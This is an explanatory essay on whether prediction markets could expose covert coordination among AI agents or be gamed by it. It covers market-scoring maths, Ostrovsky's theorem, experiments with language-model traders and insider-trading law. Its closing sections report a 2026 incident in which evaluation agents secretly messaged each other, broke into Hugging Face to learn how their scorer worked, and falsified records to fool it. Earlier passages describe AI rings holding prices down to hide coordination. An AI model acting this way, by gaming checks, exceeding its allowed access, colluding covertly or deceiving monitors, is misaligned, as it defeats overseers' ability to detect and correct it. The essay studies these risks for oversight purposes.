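# Prediction markets and covert coordination among AI systems: whether markets can reveal it or be gamed by it

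## How a prediction market prices a secret, and what hidden AI coordination is

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Early markets were mostly about elections. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, describe organised betting in New York on presidential races from the 1880s onward. Today most of the money is bet on sport, and computer programs make a large share of the trades. Anyone with information that the current price doesn't reflect can profit by trading on it, so economists treat the price as a forecast that combines what many people know.

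Companies now run large numbers of AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. These agents could work together in ways their operators have neither approved nor noticed. If someone knows of such coordination, their trades on a contract about it might move the price to reflect what they know. But AI agents can trade too, and a group of them might push the price wherever suits the group. No known experiment has tested this whole question, so any answer relies on inference from separate pieces of evidence, some from AI agents and much of it from human traders.

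### Contracts, prices and settlement

The standard contract is a bet on a yes-or-no question. A yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a no share does the reverse. One share of each always pays $1 in total, so the two prices should add up to $1. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) explains that a yes price of 60 cents implies about a 60% chance of the event, with someone taking the other side at 40 cents.

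A price of 60 cents can be read as a 60% chance because traders who disagree with it have reason to trade. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain an average of 10 cents on each yes share she buys at 60 cents, so she has reason to keep buying until the price reaches 70 cents or her money runs out. A trader who puts the chance at 50% has the same reason to sell. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, which may not match the average opinion. Crane and Strumpf note that the link between price and belief depends on how much each trader stakes. In their benchmark model, the price equals the mean belief weighted by dollars, so one rich trader can outweigh a hundred poor ones.

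Traders also learn from one another's trades. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes how a trader who thinks the price is too high sells, and how the others see the price fall, try to infer what he knows, and trade on that combined with their own knowledge. Economists call this information aggregation. It needs informed traders, who hold relevant knowledge that the price does not yet reflect, and usually noise traders, who trade for other reasons and lose on average. Noise traders give informed traders someone to trade with and make their orders harder to spot. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) recounts a classic 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which an informed trader hides orders among those of noise traders. The market maker sets the price from the total of all orders, so the price can reflect a secret before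 anyone can tell who knew it.

The accuracy of the resulting forecasts depends on how much money is bet. Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts of the 2024 US elections by Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better. In the national race, the large markets scored between 0.166 and 0.185 and the leading poll-based models between 0.241 and 0.252. But in 24 contracts on single House districts, the FiveThirtyEight model scored 0.192 and the market 0.241. Those contracts opened on Kalshi, a US exchange, six days before the vote and drew less than $250,000 in total. A contract about the conduct of AI agents would probably resemble those district contracts more than one on a presidential election.

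Settlement is the decision on how the question came out, after which the exchange pays the winning side. Most contracts concern public events, but a contract on hidden coordination has to pay on something people can observe, such as a company's admission or a regulator's finding before a fixed date. Its price therefore reflects the chance that coordination will be confirmed by that date. If a trader is certain that coordination took place but sees only a 30% chance of confirmation before the deadline, a yes share that pays $1 is worth 30 cents to her. A low price may mean that traders doubt the coordination took place, or only that they doubt it will be confirmed in time.

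### Order books and the logarithmic market scoring rule

Most exchanges match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell a given quantity at a given price. A trade happens when a buyer's offer matches a seller's. The spread, which is the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, is small in a busy market. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) gives two examples from one day in January 2012 on Intrade, a former prediction exchange. Offers on Barack Obama's re-election stood at 53.3% and 53.9%. Offers on whether Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney stood at 15.1% and 99.0%, so an observer could learn almost nothing from them. The Palin contract had little liquidity, which is the amount of money people can trade before the price moves noticeably. A market with little liquidity is called thin.

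An automated market maker gets round the missing counterparty. It is a program that always quotes a price by formula, with a sponsor's money behind it. The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Let y be the number of yes shares the program has sold and n the number of no shares. The program keeps a running total

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

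and charges each trader the difference between C after the trade and C before it, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) sets out. The parameter b, in dollars, fixes the liquidity. The price of the next sliver of a yes share is the rate at which C grows with y:

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The "no" price is 1 − p. Taking logarithms of the two prices gives two expressions for the running total, C = y − b ln p and C = n − b ln(1 − p).

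Now let a trader buy s yes shares and so move the yes price from p0 to p1. The number of no shares stays where it was. By the first expression she pays s − b ln(p1/p0). If the answer is yes she receives s dollars, so her profit is

b ln(p1/p0).

If the answer is no she receives nothing. By the second expression her payment equals −b ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), so her result is

b ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)),

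which is a loss whenever p1 is above p0.

Suppose b = $1,000 and the price is 10 cents for a contract on whether an AI developer will confirm by June that its agents coordinated without permission. An employee who has seen some troubling logs puts the chance at 40% and buys until the price reaches 40 cents. She gets 1,792 shares for $405, or about 23 cents each. She makes $1,386 if the developer confirms it and loses the $405 otherwise, so by her own estimate her expected profit is $311. It would have been $289 if she had stopped at 30 cents and $291 if she had continued to 50 cents. Her expected profit is highest when she stops at her true belief, whatever that belief and the starting price, provided that she trades once, cares only about expected profit and has enough money. With only $100 to lose, she could raise the price no further than 18.6 cents. Fortnow and Sami point out that in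 a two-outcome market a trader short of funds still moves the price towards her belief, but not all the way.

According to *LOPMM* (2026), the program's revenue depends only on where the trading starts and ends, so ten accounts that lift the price in ten steps from 10 cents to 40 earn together exactly what the employee earned alone. Splitting an order costs nothing under this rule, and it makes the buyer harder to spot. The sponsor's loss is also limited. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the limit as b times the logarithm of the number of outcomes when the market opens with no shares sold, which is $693 for a yes-or-no question with b = $1,000. A sponsor who opens the market at 10 cents risks more, up to $2,303 if the answer turns out to be yes. The sponsor's maximum loss is also the whole subsidy available to people who know the secret, though they may win more from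 noise traders. A larger b increases what they can earn and makes the price harder to move, but the sponsor can lose more.

### Polymarket and Kalshi in late 2026

The two largest platforms use order books, so the formulas above do not give their prices. The same logic of gain and loss applies, with other traders taking the sponsor's place.

Kalshi is the more conventional institution. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, approved it as an exchange in November 2020, according to Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026). Kalshi also knows who its traders are. The 2024 trading records it gave Crane and Strumpf omitted names but let them analyse traders by age, sex and home zip code. Outsiders normally can't do this because Kalshi doesn't release such data, according to Pew Research Center.

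Polymarket developed around cryptocurrency. It paid the same regulator a $1.4 million penalty in 2022 for running an unregistered platform, and in 2025 agreed to buy a licensed American exchange for $112 million. It now has a US exchange under federal rules and an older international one, which records every trade on Polygon, a blockchain that anyone can read. Traders on the international exchange use wallets, pseudonymous accounts that show their full history but not their owners' names. One person may use several wallets and several people may share one, as *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) warns. An investigator can therefore see far more of the trading on Polymarket than on Kalshi, but knows less about who is behind it. Kalshi itself, and a regulator with access to its books, can identify the traders on Kalshi.

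Everything-PR, using figures from the data site DeFi Rate, puts October 2026 volume at $98.15 billion for Kalshi and $14.77 billion for Polymarket's US exchange. For Polymarket's international exchange, TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026) counted $86.6 million a day in the 30 days to 2 November, or about $2.6 billion. TickFoundry adds up the dollars that traders paid, so a share bought for 10 cents counts as 10 cents. Other counts use the full payout, which makes the same share count as a dollar, so totals from different sources can differ widely. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports $61 billion of nominal volume on the first international exchange up to April 2026. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports only about $41.3 billion, though its records run to August, most likely because it counts volume differently.

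Little of this money is bet on questions about AI. Sport and video-game contests made up 71% of the trading that TickFoundry counted. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that about $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion in the third quarter involved parlays, which are bets that combine several outcomes. Even the 2026 midterm elections drew only $2.7 billion across both platforms, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026). High total volume can also hide thin trading in single contracts. In June, *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported that trades in contracts on financial events moved prices by unusually large amounts.

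Programs do a large share of the trading. Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, examined 1.65 billion trades on Polymarket's international exchange between September 2025 and August 2026. It classed a wallet as machine-run if the wallet placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 12,685 of 2.35 million wallets (about 0.5%) met the test, but they made 63% of the trades and 28% of the dollar volume. In August 2026, trades with a machine-run wallet on at least one side made up 49% of the dollar volume. The test misses programs that never trade around the clock. A looser test, by the finance professor Joshua Della Vedova, counts as a bot any wallet that averages 50 trades on its active days or makes 1,000 in all, so it must also count some busy humans. Silverman, Popper and Patino applied this test to Polymarket's records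 for Bloomberg in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that the wallets counted as bots were 5% of the total and made 75% of the volume.

Both counts cover only Polymarket. The closest figure for Kalshi comes from Crane and Strumpf, who found that traders with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of its election volume in the month before the 2024 vote. That is more than 150 trades a day each, which suggests, but does not prove, that they used software.

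Not every trading bot is an AI agent in the sense relevant here. According to Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, most automated trading on these platforms quickly exploits small price mismatches, which requires no judgement about the world. Bitquery's figures fit this account, with bots responsible for 55% of the money in the last 15 minutes before a contract settled and 16% when more than a week remained. A contract on hidden coordination would run for months, so today's fast bots might largely ignore it. Agents built on language models also trade on prediction markets, though nobody has published a reliable count of them. Chepkova describes one on sale, Polystrat, that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its owner, and *Prediction Arena* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models traded with real money on live markets.

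### Three kinds of joint behaviour

Covert coordination means that AI systems act jointly in a way that their operators or overseers have not approved and do not see. If a company tells a hundred agents to divide up a software project, the agents are coordinating, but not covertly, because the company assigned the work. A ring is a group of AI systems that coordinates covertly, or the group of accounts through which it trades.

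The simplest case is a group of AI systems that exchange messages, either openly on a page no supervisor reads or through signals hidden in ordinary output. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's agents communicated the first way in July 2026, using an unsanctioned message board around the time they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Messages are evidence that somebody can find, copy and show to a reporter.

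Tacit collusion is joint behaviour that keeps prices away from the competitive level without any agreement or message, so the market's logs may contain no direct evidence of it. For example, two AI programs might make a market in the same thin contract, each offering to buy at 58 cents and sell at 62. If one narrows its quotes to 59 and 61, it wins the next few trades, but then the other follows and both earn less. Programs that learn from their own profits can settle on the wide spread, which earns more as long as the rival keeps to it. Galanis cites simulations by Dou and colleagues in which AI speculators came to collude.

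Copies of one model may also act alike without coordinating. If a thousand customers give the same model the same news and ask it what to buy, a thousand similar orders may arrive within a minute, and the price will jump as if the copies had coordinated. Each copy responds only to the news, so removing one would not stop the rest from placing their orders. The distinction is less clear when a copy reasons that the others will reach the same conclusion and relies on them to do so. The copies are then acting jointly without communicating, which is closer to tacit collusion.

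Whether there is a secret for a market to price depends on which of these has happened. If the agents exchanged messages, particular people or agents can know about the coordination. If they colluded tacitly, it may be that nobody knows, including the colluding programs, until an analyst studies their behaviour. If they are just copies that behave alike, there is no coordination to reveal, although a trader who mistook their likeness for a conspiracy could still push the price up.

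### Who might know, and why the two questions meet

The agents in a ring have the most direct access to the secret because they have read the messages, and an agent with access to a trading account could trade on them. Staff at the developer come next, since they can search logs and run monitoring tools, but only on their own company's systems. Users may notice that an agent behaves oddly in their own work without being able to say why. Outside investigators include evaluators whom the developer lets in, security researchers, journalists and anyone who reads trading records on a blockchain. If a ring spanned several developers, each of these people might have only a fragment of the evidence, and combining their information would help most in that case.

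The two questions are whether a market can reveal coordination elsewhere, for instance among agents doing research inside a company, and whether coordinated agents can corrupt the market itself. The answers are related because the agents with the most to hide may also be the best-informed traders.

In the earlier example, the employee lifted the price from 10 cents to 40. A ring that wants the matter to stay quiet buys "no" shares until the "yes" price is back at 10 cents. If the confirmation comes, the ring loses $1,386, the same amount the employee gains. If it never comes, the ring gains the $405 she loses. Anyone who looks at the market afterwards sees 10 cents, the same price as if nobody had known anything. So a low price is reassuring only to the extent that rings lack the money or the accounts to hold it there. But the ring's purchases also let the next informed trader buy "yes" shares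 cheaply, and on a public ledger they leave a record that may be the first sign that the ring exists.

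## The view that informed traders would bring it to light

Optimists think colluding AI systems would struggle to hold the price down, because a single outsider who knows about the coordination can profit by pushing it back up. Reporting misconduct through ordinary channels means finding an official or journalist who will listen, handing over documents and usually giving a name. A trader only has to buy "yes" shares. The price then rises, and anyone who looks at the market can see that somebody has bet that the coordination will be exposed.

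The arithmetic also seems to support the optimists' view. If a hundred people and agents know about a ring, and each has an independent 1% chance of trading on it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. This result depends on the chances being independent. A hundred copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so they may amount to little more than one potential informant. Employees, security researchers and rival developers are more varied.

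*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, by the law professors Macey and Enriques (2026), describes informed buying on a prediction market as an "anonymous, unbiased, credible, incentive-compatible transmission of private information into a public price". Incentive-compatible means that a trader does best by acting on what she believes, as the employee did under the logarithmic market scoring rule. The word "anonymous" fits Polymarket better than Kalshi. Robin Hanson, who devised the scoring rule, has long defended insider trading in these markets on similar grounds. A sponsor who opens a market to find something out should want the people who already know it to trade.

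Some evidence from human traders supports this view. Galanis cites work by Bossaerts and colleagues on real prediction markets that used Hanson's rule. Markets with a small minority of informed traders forecast better than markets with none.

### Ostrovsky's theorem and separable contracts

The problem is harder when, instead of one employee who has read all the messages, there are several traders who each know only part of what happened and are shrewd enough to hold back. Such a trader might buy only a little at first, so that the others don't learn what she knows, and wait for a better price. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that despite these tactics, the price of any contract in a broad class he calls separable converges, as the close of trading approaches, on the value the traders would give it if they pooled everything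 they knew. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no trader could do better by changing her own strategy alone.

A contract is separable if the traders can never get stuck at an uninformative price. Write X for the payout, ω for a possible state of the world and Πi(ω) for what trader i knows in that state. The contract is non-separable if there are a probability distribution P and a price v such that

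E[X | Πi(ω)] = v

for every trader i and every state that P allows, although X differs from v in at least one of those states. Every trader then thinks the price is exactly right, whatever her private information, while the true value is still in doubt. If no such P and v exist, the contract is separable.

Suppose three auditors each inspect the logs of a different AI developer to see whether its agents posted on a hidden message board. Each developer's agents have a one-half chance of having posted, independently of the others. A contract pays $1 if the agents of all three developers posted. Galanis analyzes a contract with the same structure, in which the three findings concern a firm's sales in three countries.

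Suppose all three auditors find posts and each moves the price to her honest estimate. The first puts the chance that the other two also found posts at one in four, so she moves the price to 25 cents. If she had found nothing, she would have known that the contract was worthless and pushed the price to zero, so the others can infer that she found posts. The second auditor is now unsure only about the third company, and moves the price to 50 cents. The third infers that both of the others found posts, without any of them having shared logs, and having found posts too, she buys until the price is close to $1.

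This contract is separable. If the price were stuck at 50 cents, an auditor who had found nothing would sell, because she would know that the shares were worthless. If nobody sells, all three must have found posts, so the shares are worth $1 and everyone should buy. The same reasoning rules out any other price between zero and $1. Ostrovsky showed more generally that a contract is separable if it pays when all, any or some minimum number of the traders' separate findings are positive. One trader who knows for certain how a contract will settle is also enough to make it separable, because her own estimate is then zero or $1 and can't equal a price in between.

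Other contracts can fail to reveal what traders collectively know. Suppose two agents each picked one of two file names, with even odds, and a contract pays $1 if the names match. One auditor has seen the first agent's choice and another has seen the second's. Together they know the answer, but each alone puts the chance of a match at one half. At 50 cents neither has a reason to trade, so the price can stay there indefinitely. Ostrovsky's example of a non-separable contract has this form. It should worry anyone who hopes to expose coordination, because coordination is a relation between what several agents do, and each agent's part may look innocent by itself. If the odds were slightly uneven, traders who moved the price to their honest estimates would reveal the answer, though Ostrovsky left open whether strategic traders always would. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*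 (2024) points out that the same contract may be separable or not depending on who knows what, so a sponsor cannot be sure that careful wording will avoid the problem.

The proof of the theorem uses an imaginary observer who has no private information but sees every trade. Her beliefs must settle as the market nears its close. If they settled with the answer still in doubt, separability would guarantee that at least one trader could expect a profit from correcting the price, and that this profit would not shrink to zero. A trader who kept passing it up would not be playing her best strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

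That argument assumes that traders reason without error about what other people's trades imply, start from the same prior beliefs, can trade repeatedly before the close, and care only about their expected profit on the contract. A ring that would lose far more from exposure than it could lose on the contract violates the last assumption. Ostrovsky also could not rule out that, in a version of the model with a fixed number of equal trading periods, two fully informed traders might collude to keep the price wrong and each make a moderate profit.

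The theorem describes the price near the end of trading, so even if every assumption holds, the price could become accurate too late to help an overseer stop a ring. Ostrovsky cites a result by Dimitrov and Sami for markets that use Hanson's rule, in which the traders' findings are independent and profits count the same whenever they arrive. In these markets, no equilibrium guarantees that all uncertainty will be resolved after any finite number of trades.

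Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed, in theory and in an experiment, that even a separable contract may fail to combine what traders know if some of them can't put a precise probability on the outcome and dislike betting without one. The market's opening price can then affect how much of their information the market reveals. Nobody has a long record from which to estimate how often AI agents conspire, so traders in a contract on such conspiracies would probably be in this position.

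### How AI agents traded separable contracts

Galanis tested whether AI agents can do the reasoning that the theorem assumes. In January 2026 he ran 1,772 small markets under Hanson's rule, each with three language-model agents that received private findings and then traded in turn. All four contracts he used were separable, so fully rational traders would have priced the right answer close to $1 every time.

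When the contract paid if at least two of the three findings were positive, the agents succeeded, and the median price of the right answer was almost $1. For the auditors' contract, which required all three to be positive, it was 73 cents. In the hardest case, each agent saw the other two findings but not its own, and the contract paid if exactly two were positive. The agents then had to learn from a price not moving. The median was 50 cents, which is useless as a forecast. Letting the agents post public comments made no detectable difference, and neither did telling them to plan ahead.

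In April Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. These markets succeeded more often with the three easier contracts but not with the hardest, where prices were near 50 cents instead of strongly favoring the wrong outcome. Developers have released stronger models since then, so these figures may understate what agents can now do. Human traders also have trouble. Galanis cites Page and Siemroth, who found that prices in 664 experimental markets reflected nearly all the public information but less than half of the private information. The optimists therefore have a stronger case when one trader knows most of the story than when several traders have to piece it together from each other's trades.

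### Paying people to find out

Ostrovsky cites the standard result that purely rational traders would not trade without some outside source of profit, because anyone who received an offer would wonder what the other side knew. In sports contracts, many noise traders supply that profit. A contract on the conduct of AI agents might have very few, so several optimists want a sponsor to supply the profit instead.

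The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that markets would help policymakers and the public keep track of what goes on inside AI companies, partly by drawing private information out of insiders. It suggests subsidising the most important contracts. It also warns that some leaks would be dangerous, and that staff who expect leaks may change how they behave, for instance by writing less down. Much of the subsidy might go to the AI companies themselves, since they have the best information and trading systems. Traders in contracts on extreme outcomes would also have little use for their winnings after a catastrophe, though this matters less for a contract on coordination that somebody catches in time.

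The writer Scott Alexander has proposed paying for investigative reporting in a similar way. Newspapers earn too little from investigations because most of the people who benefit never buy the paper. Under his scheme, a reporter would bet in a market that her story is likely to move, then publish the story and fund the work from her trading profit. Some short-sellers already do this with company shares. The arrangement would suit an outside investigator who studies public blockchain records or the published output of AI agents, because she owes no employer secrecy. Her story would also make the evidence public, which a market price alone can't do.

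The cost is considerable. In the earlier example, with b = $1,000, the employee who moved the price from 10 cents to 40 could expect to make $311. For a reporter to expect $50,000 from the same move, as pay for several months' work, b would have to be about $161,000. She would have to risk about $65,000 of her own money, and the sponsor could lose up to $370,000. Those figures assume that every investigation finds something. If only one in five does, and the others earn almost nothing, all three sums would have to be five times as large.

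A reporter could also invent a story and sell her shares when the price jumped, before the market settled. Alexander answers that traders would stop believing anyone who had been wrong a few times. This should restrain a newspaper that has to publish under the same name next year, but it would do much less to restrain someone who needs only one large win, or an AI agent that can start again under another name.

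### Markets run among AI agents

Other proposals use a market-like procedure, without a public exchange, to get truthful answers out of AI models. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the idea in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, the market maker, predicts what a human judge will think about a question at the end of the process. A second model, the trader, writes the argument that will move the judge's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The market maker then takes the argument into account and predicts again. They repeat this until the predictions stop changing. The developer then keeps the market maker and discards the trader.

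No money changes hands, but the trader is rewarded like someone betting on an event she can influence. Suppose a yes share costs 20 cents and she has an argument that would raise the chance of a yes to 60%. Each dollar buys her five shares, which will then be worth $3 on average. The further the argument moves the chance from the current price, the more she stands to make. Once the price stops moving, no remaining argument should change the judge's mind by much, so the final prediction approximates what the judge would believe after hearing everything.

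Hubinger adds cross-examination, which could help reveal hidden coordination. Each argument comes with a stored copy of the model that wrote it, which the trader can question and inspect in later rounds. Exposing an earlier lie moves the prediction a long way and so earns a large reward. If the question were whether a group of agents had exchanged hidden messages, and one argument concealed the evidence, the trader would profit by producing it in a later argument.

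The scheme works only if each model tries to do well on the current step alone. A trader that planned ahead could release its evidence in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each, much as Ostrovsky's traders might hold back information. The result also depends on the judge, who may find a false argument more convincing than a true one. A more serious problem for detecting covert coordination is that Hubinger would use the market maker to help oversee both models, so if the two were coordinating, one of them would be helping to look for it.

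Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, built a simplified version and tested it on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. In each trial, the same model acted as both market maker and trader. The market maker gave an answer, its reasons and a probability, and the trader wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as much as possible. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the first and final answers on questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

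The Qwen models gained between 6 and 10 percentage points on average, depending on the test. The GPT models gained 2.7 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but lost a point on questions about justice. Two of the five GPT models did worse on four of the five tests. Some of the improvement may come simply from giving a model a second chance to think. The experiment also provides little evidence about secrets, because each question had a known answer and neither model had anything to hide. Gho and colleagues assumed that both models took part in good faith and did not test deceptive models.

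*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes a mechanism that generalises Hubinger's beyond yes-or-no forecasts. An overseer would need a mechanism like this to learn which agents took part in covert coordination and what they did.

### Whether insiders should be free to trade

This view also depends on the law letting informed people trade on public exchanges. The main American rule, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's Rule 180.1, dates from 2011 and prohibits fraud in connection with event contracts. It also prohibits trading on important nonpublic information, or passing it on, in breach of an existing duty of trust and confidence. The Commission declined to require both sides of a trade to have the same information, so a forecaster may profit from a better model, and a researcher from facts she lawfully discovered before anyone else. But an AI developer's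 employee who trades on what she read in the company's logs would normally be breaking the rule, because she owes the company confidentiality.

Serious enforcement began in 2026. In February the Commission warned that two traders disciplined by an exchange may have violated the rule, and by the end of May prosecutors had charged an Army master sergeant and a Google engineer. The exchanges have gone further than the rule. Macey and Enriques report that early in the year Kalshi and Polymarket barred candidates from betting on their own races, athletes on their own leagues, and employees on contracts tied to their employers. The ban on employees covers the AI company's staff even when they have no confidential information to misuse.

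More restrictions may follow. In June the Commission proposed a rule on which contracts exchanges may list. Under the rule, the risk that people will misuse nonpublic information would count against a contract. By August, members of Congress had introduced at least eight bills on the subject, and Macey and Enriques wrote that month that they were still pending. Two of them, H.R. 7004 in the House and S. 4188 in the Senate, would prohibit federal officials and their staff from trading on nonpublic information.

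Macey and Enriques think that much of this effort is misdirected. The stock market pays for factories and holds people's retirement savings, so insider trading there can raise the cost of capital and take valuable information from the firm that produced it. Prediction markets don't finance anything, and their only useful product is the information in their prices, which better-informed traders usually improve. Macey and Enriques would therefore leave lawfully informed traders alone and concentrate on manipulation, partly by stopping exchanges from listing what they call corruption-prone contracts, which pay out on events that a trader can influence. They compare these contracts to insurance that someone takes out on a stranger's life. One of their examples is the former congressman George Santos, who traded on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while posting misleading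 hints about his plans.

Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, had argued for more regulation earlier in 2026, after a statistical screen of Polymarket's records found many suspiciously well-timed bets. They point to several gaps in the law. The usual insider-trading theories apply to securities, and most event contracts probably aren't securities. Rule 180.1 is narrower, and at the time the Commission had never used it against a prediction-market trader in a contested case. Wire-fraud law covers stolen information only if it had commercial value to its owner, which military plans or news of a friend's engagement may not have. In their view, ordinary traders lose money to people with secret knowledge, and governments, companies and private individuals have their secrets used for profit. They consider regulating every platform that serves Americans, writing special rules for high-risk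 contracts, and extending the rule on breach of duty to clearly cover soldiers, officials and corporate insiders.

In reply to the first complaint, Macey and Enriques argue that the losers are volunteers who mostly bet for fun, and that exchanges have their own reasons to keep them. This reply is stronger for a subsidised contract on AI coordination, because the sponsor would supply much of the winnings and would know what the money was for. The complaint on behalf of the secret's owner is harder to answer, because a duty of confidentiality that protects an AI company's product plans will often also cover its record of misbehaving agents, which the optimists want revealed.

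Both sides would leave the most important informant, an employee with the troubling logs, open to punishment for trading. Macey and Enriques favor lenient rules, but they would still let employers and governments punish people who breach a confidence. They might also keep the contract off the exchanges, because it would pay if a company confirmed the coordination, and a handful of executives can decide whether and when to do that. Agents with access to a trading account could also buy yes shares and then coordinate to collect the payout. Macey and Enriques would allow exceptions where safeguards such as independent verification or the exclusion of certain participants remove this influence over the outcome. But excluding the developer's staff and agents would remove the people and programs that know most.

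For most contracts, a ban on insiders reduces accuracy only slightly. Macey and Enriques base this on a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who attribute much of Polymarket's accuracy to about 3% of accounts, run by skilled traders who work from public information. Their skill at analysing polls and injury reports is of very little use when a secret has left no public trace. A contract on hidden coordination therefore depends on insiders far more than an election contract does, and a ban would exclude many of the informants the optimists are counting on. Security researchers, journalists and people who study blockchain records could still trade on what they had lawfully found. Some insiders would probably trade anyway, under a pseudonym. Mitts and Ofir note that Polymarket's weaker regulation gave informed traders a reason to prefer it to Kalshi.

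### Paying for evidence instead

A government that wants insiders to come forward can pay them directly. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the two main US financial regulators reward individuals whose original information leads to a successful case in which penalties exceed $1 million. The reward is 10% to 30% of the money collected. A whistleblower can stay anonymous at first by reporting through a lawyer, and the law protects her from retaliation by her employer.

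Whistleblowers are useful to an overseer mainly because they hand over evidence. A log file can show which agents were involved and what they sent each other, while a price of 40 cents suggests only that somebody is worried. A trader can also make a quick profit from a false rumour, but a false report earns no reward. However, the reward covers only violations of securities and commodities law, so an employee who exposed a ring of research agents might get nothing, and cases can take years. An AI agent can't claim a reward, and neither can a person with a well-founded suspicion but no documents, though either might be able to trade.

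An overseer may be able to buy evidence without waiting for a court case. The usual obstacle is that a buyer can't judge information until she has seen it, and by then she has no need to pay for it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* builds on an earlier proposal called the Information Bazaar, in which the buyer sends a language-model agent to inspect the information and decide whether to buy it. An informant could then sell a log to an overseer at a price based on its value as evidence. The overseer would still have to trust the agent that inspected the log, which is a problem if the log is about similar agents.

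## The view that those who know would stay out or mislead

Sceptics think the case for prediction markets depends on an informant who may not exist. She has to know about the coordination, understand what she knows, think a trade is worth the risk, and trade on her real opinion early enough for the price to be useful. The price would still reflect the chance that the coordination is exposed, which may be tiny even when the coordination is real. Investigators have published much of what people and agents knew during an incident in July 2026, and their findings show how hard it can be to find such an informant.

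### What people knew about the Hugging Face attack

On 7 July OpenAI resumed a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym and began launching tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work in isolation. Many had tasks that no agent could complete in the permitted way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal system. By 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

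The agents wanted passing scores. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by forbidden means. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some also falsified their own records, hoping to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small tests. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

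Some people at OpenAI had seen parts of this much earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run posted the first such message on 12 May, asking for a missing file. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and other cases of agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using the board, but the on-call team let the evaluation continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the shared system. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, while the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the board and its significance.

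The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't know for a week. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but didn't know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found evidence the following day that its agents might be responsible, and the company announced this on 21 July.

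Suppose an exchange had listed two contracts in May. One pays "yes" holders if OpenAI confirms by the end of the year that its agents communicated without permission, and the other if it confirms that they broke into another company. OpenAI first described the message board publicly on 5 August, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The staff who saw the board in May would therefore have had about ten weeks to buy "yes" shares in the first contract. But they would have had to realise that the matter was serious enough for the company to announce, and the on-call team's decision in June suggests that some of their colleagues didn't.

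For the second contract, no OpenAI employee had inside knowledge to trade on until 20 July, the day before the announcement. Hugging Face's staff learned of the attack sooner but didn't know whose agents were behind it. After 16 July, outsiders could have bet on a culprit, but mostly by guessing. Only the agents could have moved this price in advance.

None of the agents told a human what was happening. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and declined to join, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

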